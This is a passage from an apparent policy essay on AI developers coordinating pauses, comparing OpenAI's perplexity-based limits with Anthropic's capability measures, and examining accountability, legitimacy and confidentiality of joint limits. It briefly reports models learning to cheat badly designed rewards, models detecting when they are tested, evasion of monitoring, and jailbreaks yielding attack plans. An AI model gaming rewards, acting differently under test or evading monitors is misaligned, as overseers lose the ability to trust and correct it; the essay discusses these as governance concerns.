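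Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers can pause voluntarily under public pressure, which requires little of them but would probably fail if they face a prisoner's dilemma. They can sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. They can all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells them when to pause. Or the law can require the tests and the pauses. A shared auditor reduces the temptation to test badly and could keep each developer's detailed results from the others. Felstead points out that a pause works because of commitment, notice, checks and penalties for defection, which also help to prove an agreement among competitors. A statutory duty would largely avoid that problem.

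### Amodei's checkpoints and input limits

Coordinated pausing begins after a test has found a problem. Amodei's September essay is about restraining the growth of capabilities before that point. The outside evaluators from its first step would check that companies were keeping to the limits on progress agreed in the second step.

Such limits can be checkpoints or limits on inputs. At a checkpoint, a developer has to show that it has aligned and safeguarded its current model before it builds a stronger one. This lets developers with better safety methods move sooner, but somebody has to judge whether their evidence is good enough. A limit on inputs restricts things like computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as the most representative form of pacing. Computing power is easier to measure than safety,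 but it can be a poor guide to how capable a model is. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A cap based on those outside estimates would have allowed models much more capable than intended.

By November Amodei wanted a more specific limit on AI's use in research, with Congress making every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days on its own, with an exemption for safety and security work, and moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. None of these measures requires delaying a public launch. Conversely, a company could withhold a model from the public for a year while using it every day to speed up its own research.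 ChinaTalk therefore doesn't count release delays as pacing.

### OpenAI's perplexity limits and Kaplan's reply

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure on which developers could base common limits. Perplexity, which he explained in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki reported its logarithm, also called the loss: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 when OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76.

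Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. This is his best argument for the measure, because a developer can test only for dangers it has thought of, while perplexity might indicate that something new is coming. He wants developers to commit to not crossing a shared limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

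Altman and Brockman adopted the idea eight days later and set out two principles for it. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They also complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, which is the same uncertainty that keeps players from cooperating in an assurance game.

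Pachocki admitted that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any one task, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also leaves out what happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart.

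Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, built the main reply on that last weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the proposal, released Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss makes a poor basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for solving problems, and this can make it far more capable while barely changing its loss. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks:

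| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports two further objections from Kaplan. Developers could game the measure once they had to satisfy it. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat to raise its score. Anthropic's automated tests offer some support for the second objection, because its models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour. But Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes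 that trend harder to trust.

These objections are decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but they are weaker against OpenAI's proposal, since Pachocki and Altman both wanted other measurements too. Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors inside the companies. The two companies therefore agree on more than the headlines suggested, but they have not agreed on which measurement should stop a company when the measurements disagree. That choice has commercial effects, because a limit on pretraining is hardest on the company that is best at pretraining, and a limit on finished models is hardest on the company that gets the most out of reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that the heights of the two published curves can't be compared,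 so outsiders cannot yet work out which company OpenAI's measure would stop first.

### Checking compliance

Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know that Anthropic's delay had happened. They never saw the original November date and won't see training start in January. The company also decides what counts as safety work under its 14-day rule. This criticism may be a little too harsh, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a prospectus can only support the claim that the schedule changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a competitor needs to check from week to week whether Anthropic is keeping its word, and a prospectus doesn't make that possible.

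Public releases are much easier to check than training or internal research, since everyone can see them, but limits on releases don't restrict internal use. Limits on training and internal research could slow the race, but verifying them requires someone inside the company. Embedded evaluators are supposed to do this. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

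### Developers outside the agreement

If A and B delay and a third company, C, releases, C gets the gains of releasing alone and A and B take the losses. One outsider could also start to undo a wider agreement. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor's dangerous release.

The usual example of a developer outside the agreement is a Chinese one. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. This suggests that waiting to get further ahead could postpone a slowdown forever.

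ChinaTalk argues that the danger is smaller than it looks, at least for release delays. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American companies, such as by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk thinks they probably would not erase it. The argument is weaker for knowledge that leaks through staff, stolen secrets or research gossip, because delaying a release does not stop those leaks. It also does not cover an American company that stays out of the joint limits and has its own computing power, and Zuckerberg did not endorse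 Amodei's call.

### A common standard set too low

A voluntary limit has to be acceptable to the least cautious company whose participation the others need. The easiest limit to agree on is one that nobody expects to reach soon. If developers expect to reach a loss of 0.70 next year, a limit of 0.70 might change their plans and a limit of 0.60 would not, but they could announce either as a historic agreement. OpenAI's proposal leaves open whether its limit would change developers' plans. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan does not specify the milestone for going further or who would verify it.

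Companies can also weaken a standard after adopting it. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic already keeps one framework to comply with California law and another that it treats as the real one.

A low standard could still do some good by bringing the least careful developer up to it. It does harm if legislators treat it as a reason not to act, or if a company that would have gone further decides it has done enough. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. A private agreement would need similar terms to keep its minimum from becoming the most that developers do.

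### Competition on safety

Developers also compete to look responsible, and a common standard could weaken that competition. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Employees can also apply pressure by leaving. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

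Amodei has a stake in the story he tells, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. Competition for job applicants also rewards the practices they can see, which may not be the ones that prevent disasters. Even so, it gives companies a reason to do better than their rivals. Much of that incentive would disappear if companies agreed to adopt the same safeguards at the same time, or not to advertise stricter ones. Most of it would remain if they agreed only on minimum safeguards and each stayed free to wait longer, test more rigorously and tell the public about it.

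The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan was competition of this sort. Each published data that developers normally keep private, and Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show where its proposal failed. If the two companies had chosen a measure in a closed working group, they might have adopted the same limit without the public learning that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

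## What accountability requires, and to whom developers owe it

Kaplan publicly questioned OpenAI's perplexity proposal and found it inadequate. OpenAI did not have to reply, and Kaplan would have had no recourse if it hadn't. Criticism from rivals is useful, but it is only part of accountability.

Mark Bovens (2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the institutions of the European Union. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences include fines, dismissal, bad publicity and a veto, and the forum need not impose them itself.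 An ombudsman, for example, often exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it. But Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

By this definition, OpenAI's confirmation of the private talks in September 2026 was not accountability. Lehane chose to give the briefing and chose what to leave out, and reporters could not make him say more. The White House accord does not meet the definition either. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord puts the companies' boards in charge of the audits, and that no government body receives the results or can punish a breach. The court hearing *Buist* could become a forum in the full sense if the case survives, because it can compel answers and award damages, but it can only judge whether the companies broke competition law.

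People often say accountability when they mean transparency, responsibility or legitimacy. Transparency lets outsiders see what a company has done, but it doesn't require anyone to look, ask questions or act on the answers. Responsibility concerns who caused an outcome and could have acted otherwise. An engineer can be responsible for a disaster without having to answer to anyone for it, and a chief executive may have to answer for someone else's mistake.

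Legitimacy concerns whether the actor had the right to decide. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI governance systems on legitimacy and accountability separately. It assesses accountability by Bovens's conditions of information, debate and judgement, and legitimacy by democratic authorisation and public reasoning. Three developers could submit a joint limit to a strict auditor, answer every question and pay a fine for each breach, and still have had no right to set the limit for everyone else.

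Accountability also comes after the fact. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, contrast it with checks and balances, which can stop an action in advance. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. Expecting to answer for a decision later may make a developer more careful, but accountability alone is not enough for irreversible decisions such as releasing a model's weights, because no forum can recall the model once people have downloaded them.

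### Those who grant power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane argue that disputes about accountability often go unresolved because the two sides have different models of it in mind. Critics call the World Bank unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its policies affect. Its officials reply that they answer to the governments that created and fund it. Each side is right under its own model.

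In the delegation model, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it. The people given power may be agents, who have to do what they are told, or trustees, who may use their own judgement within the duties of their office. A judge, for example, is a trustee and sometimes has to rule against the wishes of whoever appointed them. In the participation model, people with power answer to the people their decisions affect.

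AI developers are fairly accountable under the delegation model, because their shareholders supply the money and elect directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But Grant and Keohane argue that accountability to shareholders is no substitute for accountability to outsiders, since shareholders have little reason to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense. They also warn that looking only at delegation means overlooking the accountability gaps of organisations that never received their power from the public, including multinational companies. A developer and its critics can therefore disagree about whether it is accountable and both be right, if the developer means accountable to shareholders and the critics mean accountable to outsiders.

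### Seven mechanisms, applied to one developer and to two

Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding power to account in world politics. Suppose developer A decides to release a model after three months of safety testing. Now suppose A and developer B agree that each will test for three months and then release.

| Mechanism | A decides alone | A and B decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: superiors discipline subordinates | A's board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive | Each board controls only its own company, and nobody is superior to both |
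| Supervisory: one organisation oversees another | Government testers can examine the model but not block it | Nobody oversees the agreement unless the law or the companies appoint someone |
| Fiscal: funders demand reports and can withhold money | Large investors can ask questions before they invest more | A joint body would have to satisfy the companies that pay for it |
| Legal: courts apply the law | Courts can hear claims that A caused harm or misled investors | Courts can also hear competition claims |
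| Market: customers and investors go elsewhere | Customers can switch to B | Customers find the same limit at B |
| Peer: similar organisations judge one another | B can criticise A's tests | B can check that A complies, but has a reason to defend the limit |
| Public reputational: the public thinks better or worse of the actor | People can compare A with B | A and B share the credit and the blame |

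Coordination strengthens legal accountability, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies when developers agree to delay a release but not when one developer delays on its own. But a competition court would ask how the agreement affected competition, not whether a three-month delay was long enough to make the model safe.

Someone injured by the model could sue over that, and A would probably answer that it had followed the common standard. American courts treat following a common standard as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Public certification could protect A more. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants*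 (2026) warns that it has historically given companies a formidable defence in court, and calls for them to stay liable even when they comply.

Coordination weakens the market mechanism most. A hospital that wants more than three months of testing can no longer buy a more thoroughly tested model from B, and a software company that wants less can no longer buy one released earlier. Customers may not know what they have lost because, as Il Foglio remarks, no consumer misses a model they have never tried. Investors are unlikely to complain on their behalf, especially those who own shares in both companies.

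Coordination also removes differences between developers that outsiders could use to question their choices. If developer A tests a model for three months and developer B tests one for nine, a journalist can ask A why it stopped so early without knowing how either model works internally. Regulators sometimes use such differences deliberately. The water regulator for England and Wales, for example, judges each company's costs partly by what other companies spend. If A and B agree to test for three months, their matching behaviour looks like evidence that three months is right.

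Peer accountability grows stronger within the group but does less to protect outsiders. A and B will watch each other closely for breaches of the limit, because each loses if the other cheats, but neither gains by telling the public that the limit is too low. Grant and Keohane noticed the same danger in informal networks of central bankers and securities regulators, whose cooperation "could easily become collusion against the interests of outsiders". They saw differences among the members as the restraint on such a network. OpenAI and Anthropic have different interests, as their dispute over perplexity showed, and their rivalry gives outsiders some protection, except against a limit that suits both companies.

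### Many hands

A reputation can suffer only if people know whom to blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson named the difficulty of assigning responsibility "the problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) includes the case of a 2010 drilling rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico that killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three companies, BP, Halliburton and Transocean. BP's managers had approved riskier pipes than the company's own standards required, Halliburton's cementing procedure had known flaws, and Transocean had skipped a certification that might have caught faulty equipment. When the rig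 exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. Several government agencies shared oversight, and none had overall authority.

A joint limit on AI releases could divide the work in a similar way. Developer A designs the hacking test, Developer B proposes the pass mark, a shared auditor runs the test, and a White House official urges them all to move quickly. If the model then helps someone shut down a power grid, each of them can blame the others. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of it. Like the oil spill, most failures of a joint limit would look more like fragmented responsibility, so investigators with good records could still find out who did what.

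Thompson rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If it excused one person, it would excuse everyone who could have taken that person's place, and nobody would be responsible. Developers in a race use a similar excuse when they say that holding back a model achieves little because a rival will release a similar one. The prediction may well be correct, but a developer that acts on it is still responsible for its own release. An agreement could make responsibility clearer, because a company whose rivals have promised to wait can no longer say that they would have gone ahead.

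Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands, where many people contribute to a decision and it is hard to say who is responsible. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member for everything, or each individual for their own contribution. An informal agreement between developers has no organisation to sue and nobody at the top. Bovens thinks it is usually unfair to hold every member answerable for the whole, but appropriate for small collegial bodies such as a cabinet. Three companies that set a limit together are such a body, and it seems reasonable that each should answer for the entire limit, including the parts it argued against in private.

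Individual accountability needs records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers name an owner for each consequential decision and record, before acting, who challenged it and what they said. The authors argue that a record makes someone answerable, but that if it can never change anything, "the name is decoration". They found no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers in advance who are both independent and knowledgeable, though he admits that these qualities conflict, because people learn how an industry works mostly by being close to it.

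Responsibility for a decision is harder to assign when AI systems contribute to it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it remains unclear which decisions to proceed or stop the developers reserve for people. Suppose that a developer's AI agents run the tests, summarise the results and recommend a release, and a manager approves it after reading one page. The record would name the manager as the approver, but somebody would have to check whether the manager had enough information to refuse.

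### Whether a joint limit is public power

So far the question has been how developers could answer for a joint limit. Some critics deny that they have any business setting one. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asks whether an industry-controlled body is the place for decisions that affect the whole of humanity. The full argument behind the question has five premises:

1. A joint limit on releases settles how much risk outsiders bear and which tools they must do without.
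2. Outsiders cannot avoid the decision by turning to someone else.
3. Making such decisions for people who cannot avoid them is an exercise of public power, whoever does it.
4. Public power is legitimate only if the public has authorised it.
5. The public has not authorised AI developers to set these limits.

If all five hold, developers need public authorisation before they set a joint limit.

The first premise is true of limits on releases but mostly false of shared warnings about jailbreaks. The argument therefore does not apply to most of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing.

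The second premise is clearly true of risk, since nobody can opt out of a cyberattack on the local hospital. It is less clearly true of customers, who may find a substitute outside the agreement. Il Foglio cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the best open model trailed the best closed one by only 3.3% in March 2026. But a limit that customers can easily avoid will do little for safety, because attackers can avoid it too. The premise therefore fits a joint limit better the more that limit achieves.

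The third premise is the hardest to defend. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) supports it with the example of online platforms, whose private rules on speech and visibility have public effects. But carmakers also affect the public when they decide, within the law, how good their brakes are, and we don't regard them as governments. Similarly, A imposes risks on outsiders even when it releases a model without an agreement. An agreement goes further by turning A's decision about its own product into a rule for several companies, which replaces the different decisions they would otherwise have made.

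The US Supreme Court considered a stronger version of this problem in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including companies that objected. The Court struck the law down, partly because it gave private parties power over competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. A voluntary AI limit is milder, since Cohere or any other company that had not signed could ignore it. That would change if insurers, cloud providers or government buyers began to require compliance.

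The classic source for the fourth premise is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), which argues that rulers hold power as a trust and abuse it when they act outside the trust's purposes. In Grant and Keohane's summary of this tradition, delegation distinguishes authority from raw power, and nobody acquires authority through wealth or superior force. A legislature could authorise the limits without voting on every model, by stating their purpose, letting a body with some discretion set them, and judging the results afterwards.

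The White House accord complicates the fifth premise, because an elected president signed it and encouraged the companies to write standards. But the accord is better described as encouragement than as delegation, because it did not define an office, limit the companies' discretion or give the public a way to take the power back. The companies also cannot easily claim that the public silently consented. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

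The argument is therefore strong against a limit that covers most of the market and sets a level of risk. It is weaker against a limit that only a few companies adopt, and it hardly applies to shared warnings or test methods. Developers have three replies, some stronger than others.

#### Companies may decline to sell

AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* noted in September that any leading developer could in theory slow down whenever it wanted. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that the companies control their own release calendars and that none had named a model it would delay. If each developer may wait without permission, it is not obvious why they need permission to wait together.

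If a town has two pharmacies, each may choose to close on Sundays. But if they agree that both will close, anyone who falls ill on a Sunday has nowhere to buy medicine, and each pharmacy has used its freedom over its own hours to control the other's. The American philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that an owner's right to withhold what others need is already a kind of power over them. Owners who agree to withhold something together have more of this power than each has alone.

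The reply also does not account for the fact that a limit on release permits release once the limit is met. A and B's rule keeps a model off the market for three months and then allows its release, whether or not it is safe by then. A company's right not to sell something does not include a right to expose other people to danger. The reply is therefore only a partial defence of two developers that delay together, though it is a good one of a developer that delays alone.

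#### Developers know more than anyone else

A developer's own staff know its models better than anyone outside the company, and House Speaker Johnson has said that the companies know far more about safety standards than Congress. Grant and Keohane agree that officeholders often receive power because of their expertise. But in that case, someone has assessed the experts and chosen to trust them, and can later withdraw that trust. Expertise is a good reason to delegate power to someone, but being an expert does not mean that anyone has delegated it. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, similarly objects to Anthropic's written principles for its models, arguing that serious intellectual work does not confer democratic authority.

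Experts also have no special knowledge of how much danger is worth accepting. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued this in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) about nuclear strategy, where specialists were making largely moral choices. Altman recently made such a judgment about AI when he said, in an interview that Austin quotes, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Testing a model can't show whether he is right.

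Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold, it had to judge both what the tests meant and how much doubt was tolerable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, suggests leaving the diagnosis of technical incidents to experts, which seems right. Developers deserve deference on whether a model can break into a network, but much less on how often the public should have to accept such break-ins.

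#### Waiting for legislatures may be more dangerous

The best of the replies is that developers may be able to act sooner than legislators. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a test in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office pretended to be planning attacks. Four leading chatbots each took less than 12 hours to give them usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid. If developers can agree on a safeguard against that next week, it would be perverse to make them wait two years for a statute. Even *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

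Locke also wrote that legislatures are often too slow for emergencies, so the executive may act without a law, and may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. But he gave this power to a ruler who already held the people's trust, and he expected the people to judge how the ruler had used it. AI developers don't start with that trust, which makes the judgement afterwards more important. The same forum post takes a compatible view of AI emergencies: the response has to be quick, but within limits that the public has already set.

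An emergency can justify a temporary limit but not a permanent private authority, so a joint limit defended as urgent should have an expiry date and give way to public rules when they arrive. The three developers planning a standards body reportedly wanted federal oversight and failed to get it, which makes their appeal to urgency more believable. A complaint that government was too slow would be less convincing from a company that had lobbied against oversight.

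### When everyone is affected

If developers need authorisation, one natural source is the people their decisions affect. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should have some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman law code of Justinian. They introduce it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas single-handedly cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries gain and others get worse storms, but only Texas and the United States have any legal say, and neither uses it. Releasing a very capable AI model is similar, because a private developer's decision can affect people in countries that have no legal say over it.

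Dahl, who gave the all-affected principle its modern form, called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But he also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders, recalling a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. The principle is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on almost everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading, but that the principle then no longer serves its original purpose of telling us where to draw the boundaries of a democratic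 group.

People can also be affected by a decision without being wronged by it. A shop that loses customers to a better one has no claim to vote on its rival's opening hours. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for global democracy usually don't specify what the wrong is. For AI releases, it helps to count only serious interests, such as physical safety or the ability to defend a hospital's computers, though a large share of humanity still has such interests at stake.

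A rival principle gives the vote only to people who are subject to the law in question. It suits states better, although Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find difficulties even in its best version. It fits a private limit poorly because such a limit legally binds nobody outside the agreement, so outsiders would have no say. If Congress replaced the private limit with a law, the principle would give Americans a say but still exclude a Kenyan hospital that faced the same cyberattack.

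In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang want to include that hospital's patients through a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of developers and governments. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure rival companies or governments if developers engage them and set the thresholds they apply. Choosing the assembly's members by lot would avoid the need for billions of people to vote. But Grant and Keohane doubted that there was a global public for such institutions to represent, and a company could ignore the assembly unless a state or contract made its decisions binding.

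Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of the principle, which developers could satisfy now. For example, decision-makers can have a duty to review how their choices affect people who have no vote. Before their three-month limit took effect, A and B could publish whom they expected it to protect, whom it would leave exposed, and which longer and shorter limits they had rejected. They could then answer objections from the operators of hospitals and power grids. The Kenyan hospital would still have no vote, but it could object to what the companies published, and they would have to reply.

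## When confidentiality can be justified

Some reasons for a joint limit are dangerous to publish. Suppose developers A and B agreed on a three-month limit because they found a jailbreak that makes both their models explain how to shut down a power grid. Publishing the jailbreak would help attackers more than it would help hospitals. But A and B can keep the jailbreak secret and still tell the public that they met and what they decided.

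Companies that talk in private can hide at least six things: that the talks exist, who takes part, what rules govern them, what people say, what they decide, and why. In the power grid case, A and B have a strong reason to hide what their engineers said about the jailbreak. They may also need to hide the engineers' names, because a hacker who wanted the technique could use them to work out whose email to break into. That is no reason to hide the names of the companies. Attackers would learn nothing useful from the rules on who may receive the information. People will notice the decision anyway when the two expected models don't come out, and A and B could explain it in general terms by saying that a flaw in both models lets users get help with attacks on infrastructure.

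Occasionally even the existence of talks is sensitive. If A and B are tracking an intruder who is still inside both their networks, announcing a meeting about it would alert the intruder. American agencies handle such cases with a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) finds this defensible as long as the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and somebody checks that agencies use only those grounds. A and B would also lose this justification once the intruder was gone.

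### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets, which people know are being kept from them, from deep secrets, which they don't know exist. Her example was a closed meeting that a boss holds about an employee's performance. The employee can ask what was said only if she knows the meeting took place. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) applied the distinction to government and treated depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. By this measure, telling one outside official makes a secret shallower than telling ten more employees of the same company.

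The talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were largely secret until The Information revealed them in September 2026. Reporters then got incomplete answers, but in August nobody could have pressed for better ones because the talks were still secret.

Some deep secrets, meaning those whose existence is hidden, are innocent, such as the surprise parties Pozen mentions. But few of the usual arguments for confidentiality justify hiding that a conversation took place, because most of them concern what was said in it.

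### Four grounds for secrecy, and the evidence for them

Confidentiality is most clearly justified when it protects dangerous details. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some safety tools that it considers "too sensitive to release publicly". That reason is plausible for a collection of working jailbreaks. It is less certain how much secrecy achieves, because the Government Accountability Office's test of chatbots suggested that attackers can sometimes succeed without a secret technique.

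Unpatched weaknesses justify secrecy for a limited time. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it later, and Google's security team normally allows 90 days. AI developers have done something similar. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. But some jailbreaks exploit general weaknesses that nobody knows how to repair. If developers had to keep these secret until they were repaired, they might never disclose them, so a fixed deadline for publishing at least a general description is safer.

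Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for confidentiality once a developer has shared the information with a rival. If one developer has told another its model's test score, the competitor with the most to gain already has it. Publication could still help smaller competitors, but most of the people who don't have the score are customers, journalists and officials. Trade secrecy is a better reason for not telling the rival at all, or for giving the score to an outside body instead.

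One argument for confidentiality is that people admit mistakes and change their minds more readily in private. James Madison thought that the delegates who wrote the US Constitution would have felt bound to defend their first positions if they had debated in public. Central banks provide better evidence. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve began preparing to publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings after a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage, whose study the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, found that publicity made participants less willing to voice dissent. Hansen, McMahon and Prat later studied the same change and also found more conformity, but they found better preparation too, and judged that the benefit probably outweighed the harm. Even delayed publication is therefore likely to make developers less frank, though it would not necessarily make their decisions worse.

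A participant's account of negotiations over the 1990 Clean Air Act, in a report by the American Political Science Association, also supports negotiating in private. According to the participant, senators meeting behind closed doors did little horse-trading and mostly looked for solutions that both sides could accept. When they disagreed over whether 10 or 12 cities had to miss a pollution target before stricter car standards would apply, Senator John Breaux remarked that "there has to be a number between 10 and 12". The account illustrates compromise, but nothing in it suggests that 11 was the best threshold for public health.

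Companies also keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. The fear that an engineer's honest report of a flaw could become evidence against the employer is a version of the candour argument and deserves some weight. But secrecy is not justified when the company's fear is that the agreement itself is illegal.

### Thompson's test

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, starts from a dilemma about accountability. Citizens have to know about a policy to judge it, but some policies they might well approve of, such as police raids, would fail if everyone knew the details. According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Thompson holds that some of the best reasons for secrecy are the same as the reasons for openness, because secrecy and openness can both serve democratic government.

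Under his test, the secrecy must be necessary, and officials may hide a fact only if the public can debate the decision to hide facts of that kind. He calls this second condition second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. Citizens can't know the date of a surprise raid, for example, but they can debate whether the police should carry out such raids, who should approve them and when the police should report the results.

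The test needs its second part because people cannot hold officials to account for things they don't know about, even if the secrecy was necessary (Blog of the APA, 2026). The test also improves on an older one from Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. Nearly any secret can pass Kant's test if its keeper states the principle vaguely enough. For example, A and B could hide almost anything under the reasonable-sounding principle "We hide information when revealing it would do harm." Thompson requires an actual debate, in which somebody can ask them what counts as harm and who decides.

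Outsiders often can't judge whether a secret was necessary without seeing it. An independent reader with full access can partly solve this problem by confirming that each hidden item meets one of the published grounds for confidentiality. The public must then trust the reader instead of the companies.

Thompson wrote about governments, whereas companies don't normally have to justify their secrets to anyone. Sharing information about a jailbreak is close to ordinary business for two developers. But if they jointly decide how much risk everyone else will bear, they are acting much more like a government, and the full test seems appropriate.

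### Chambers on what happens behind closed doors

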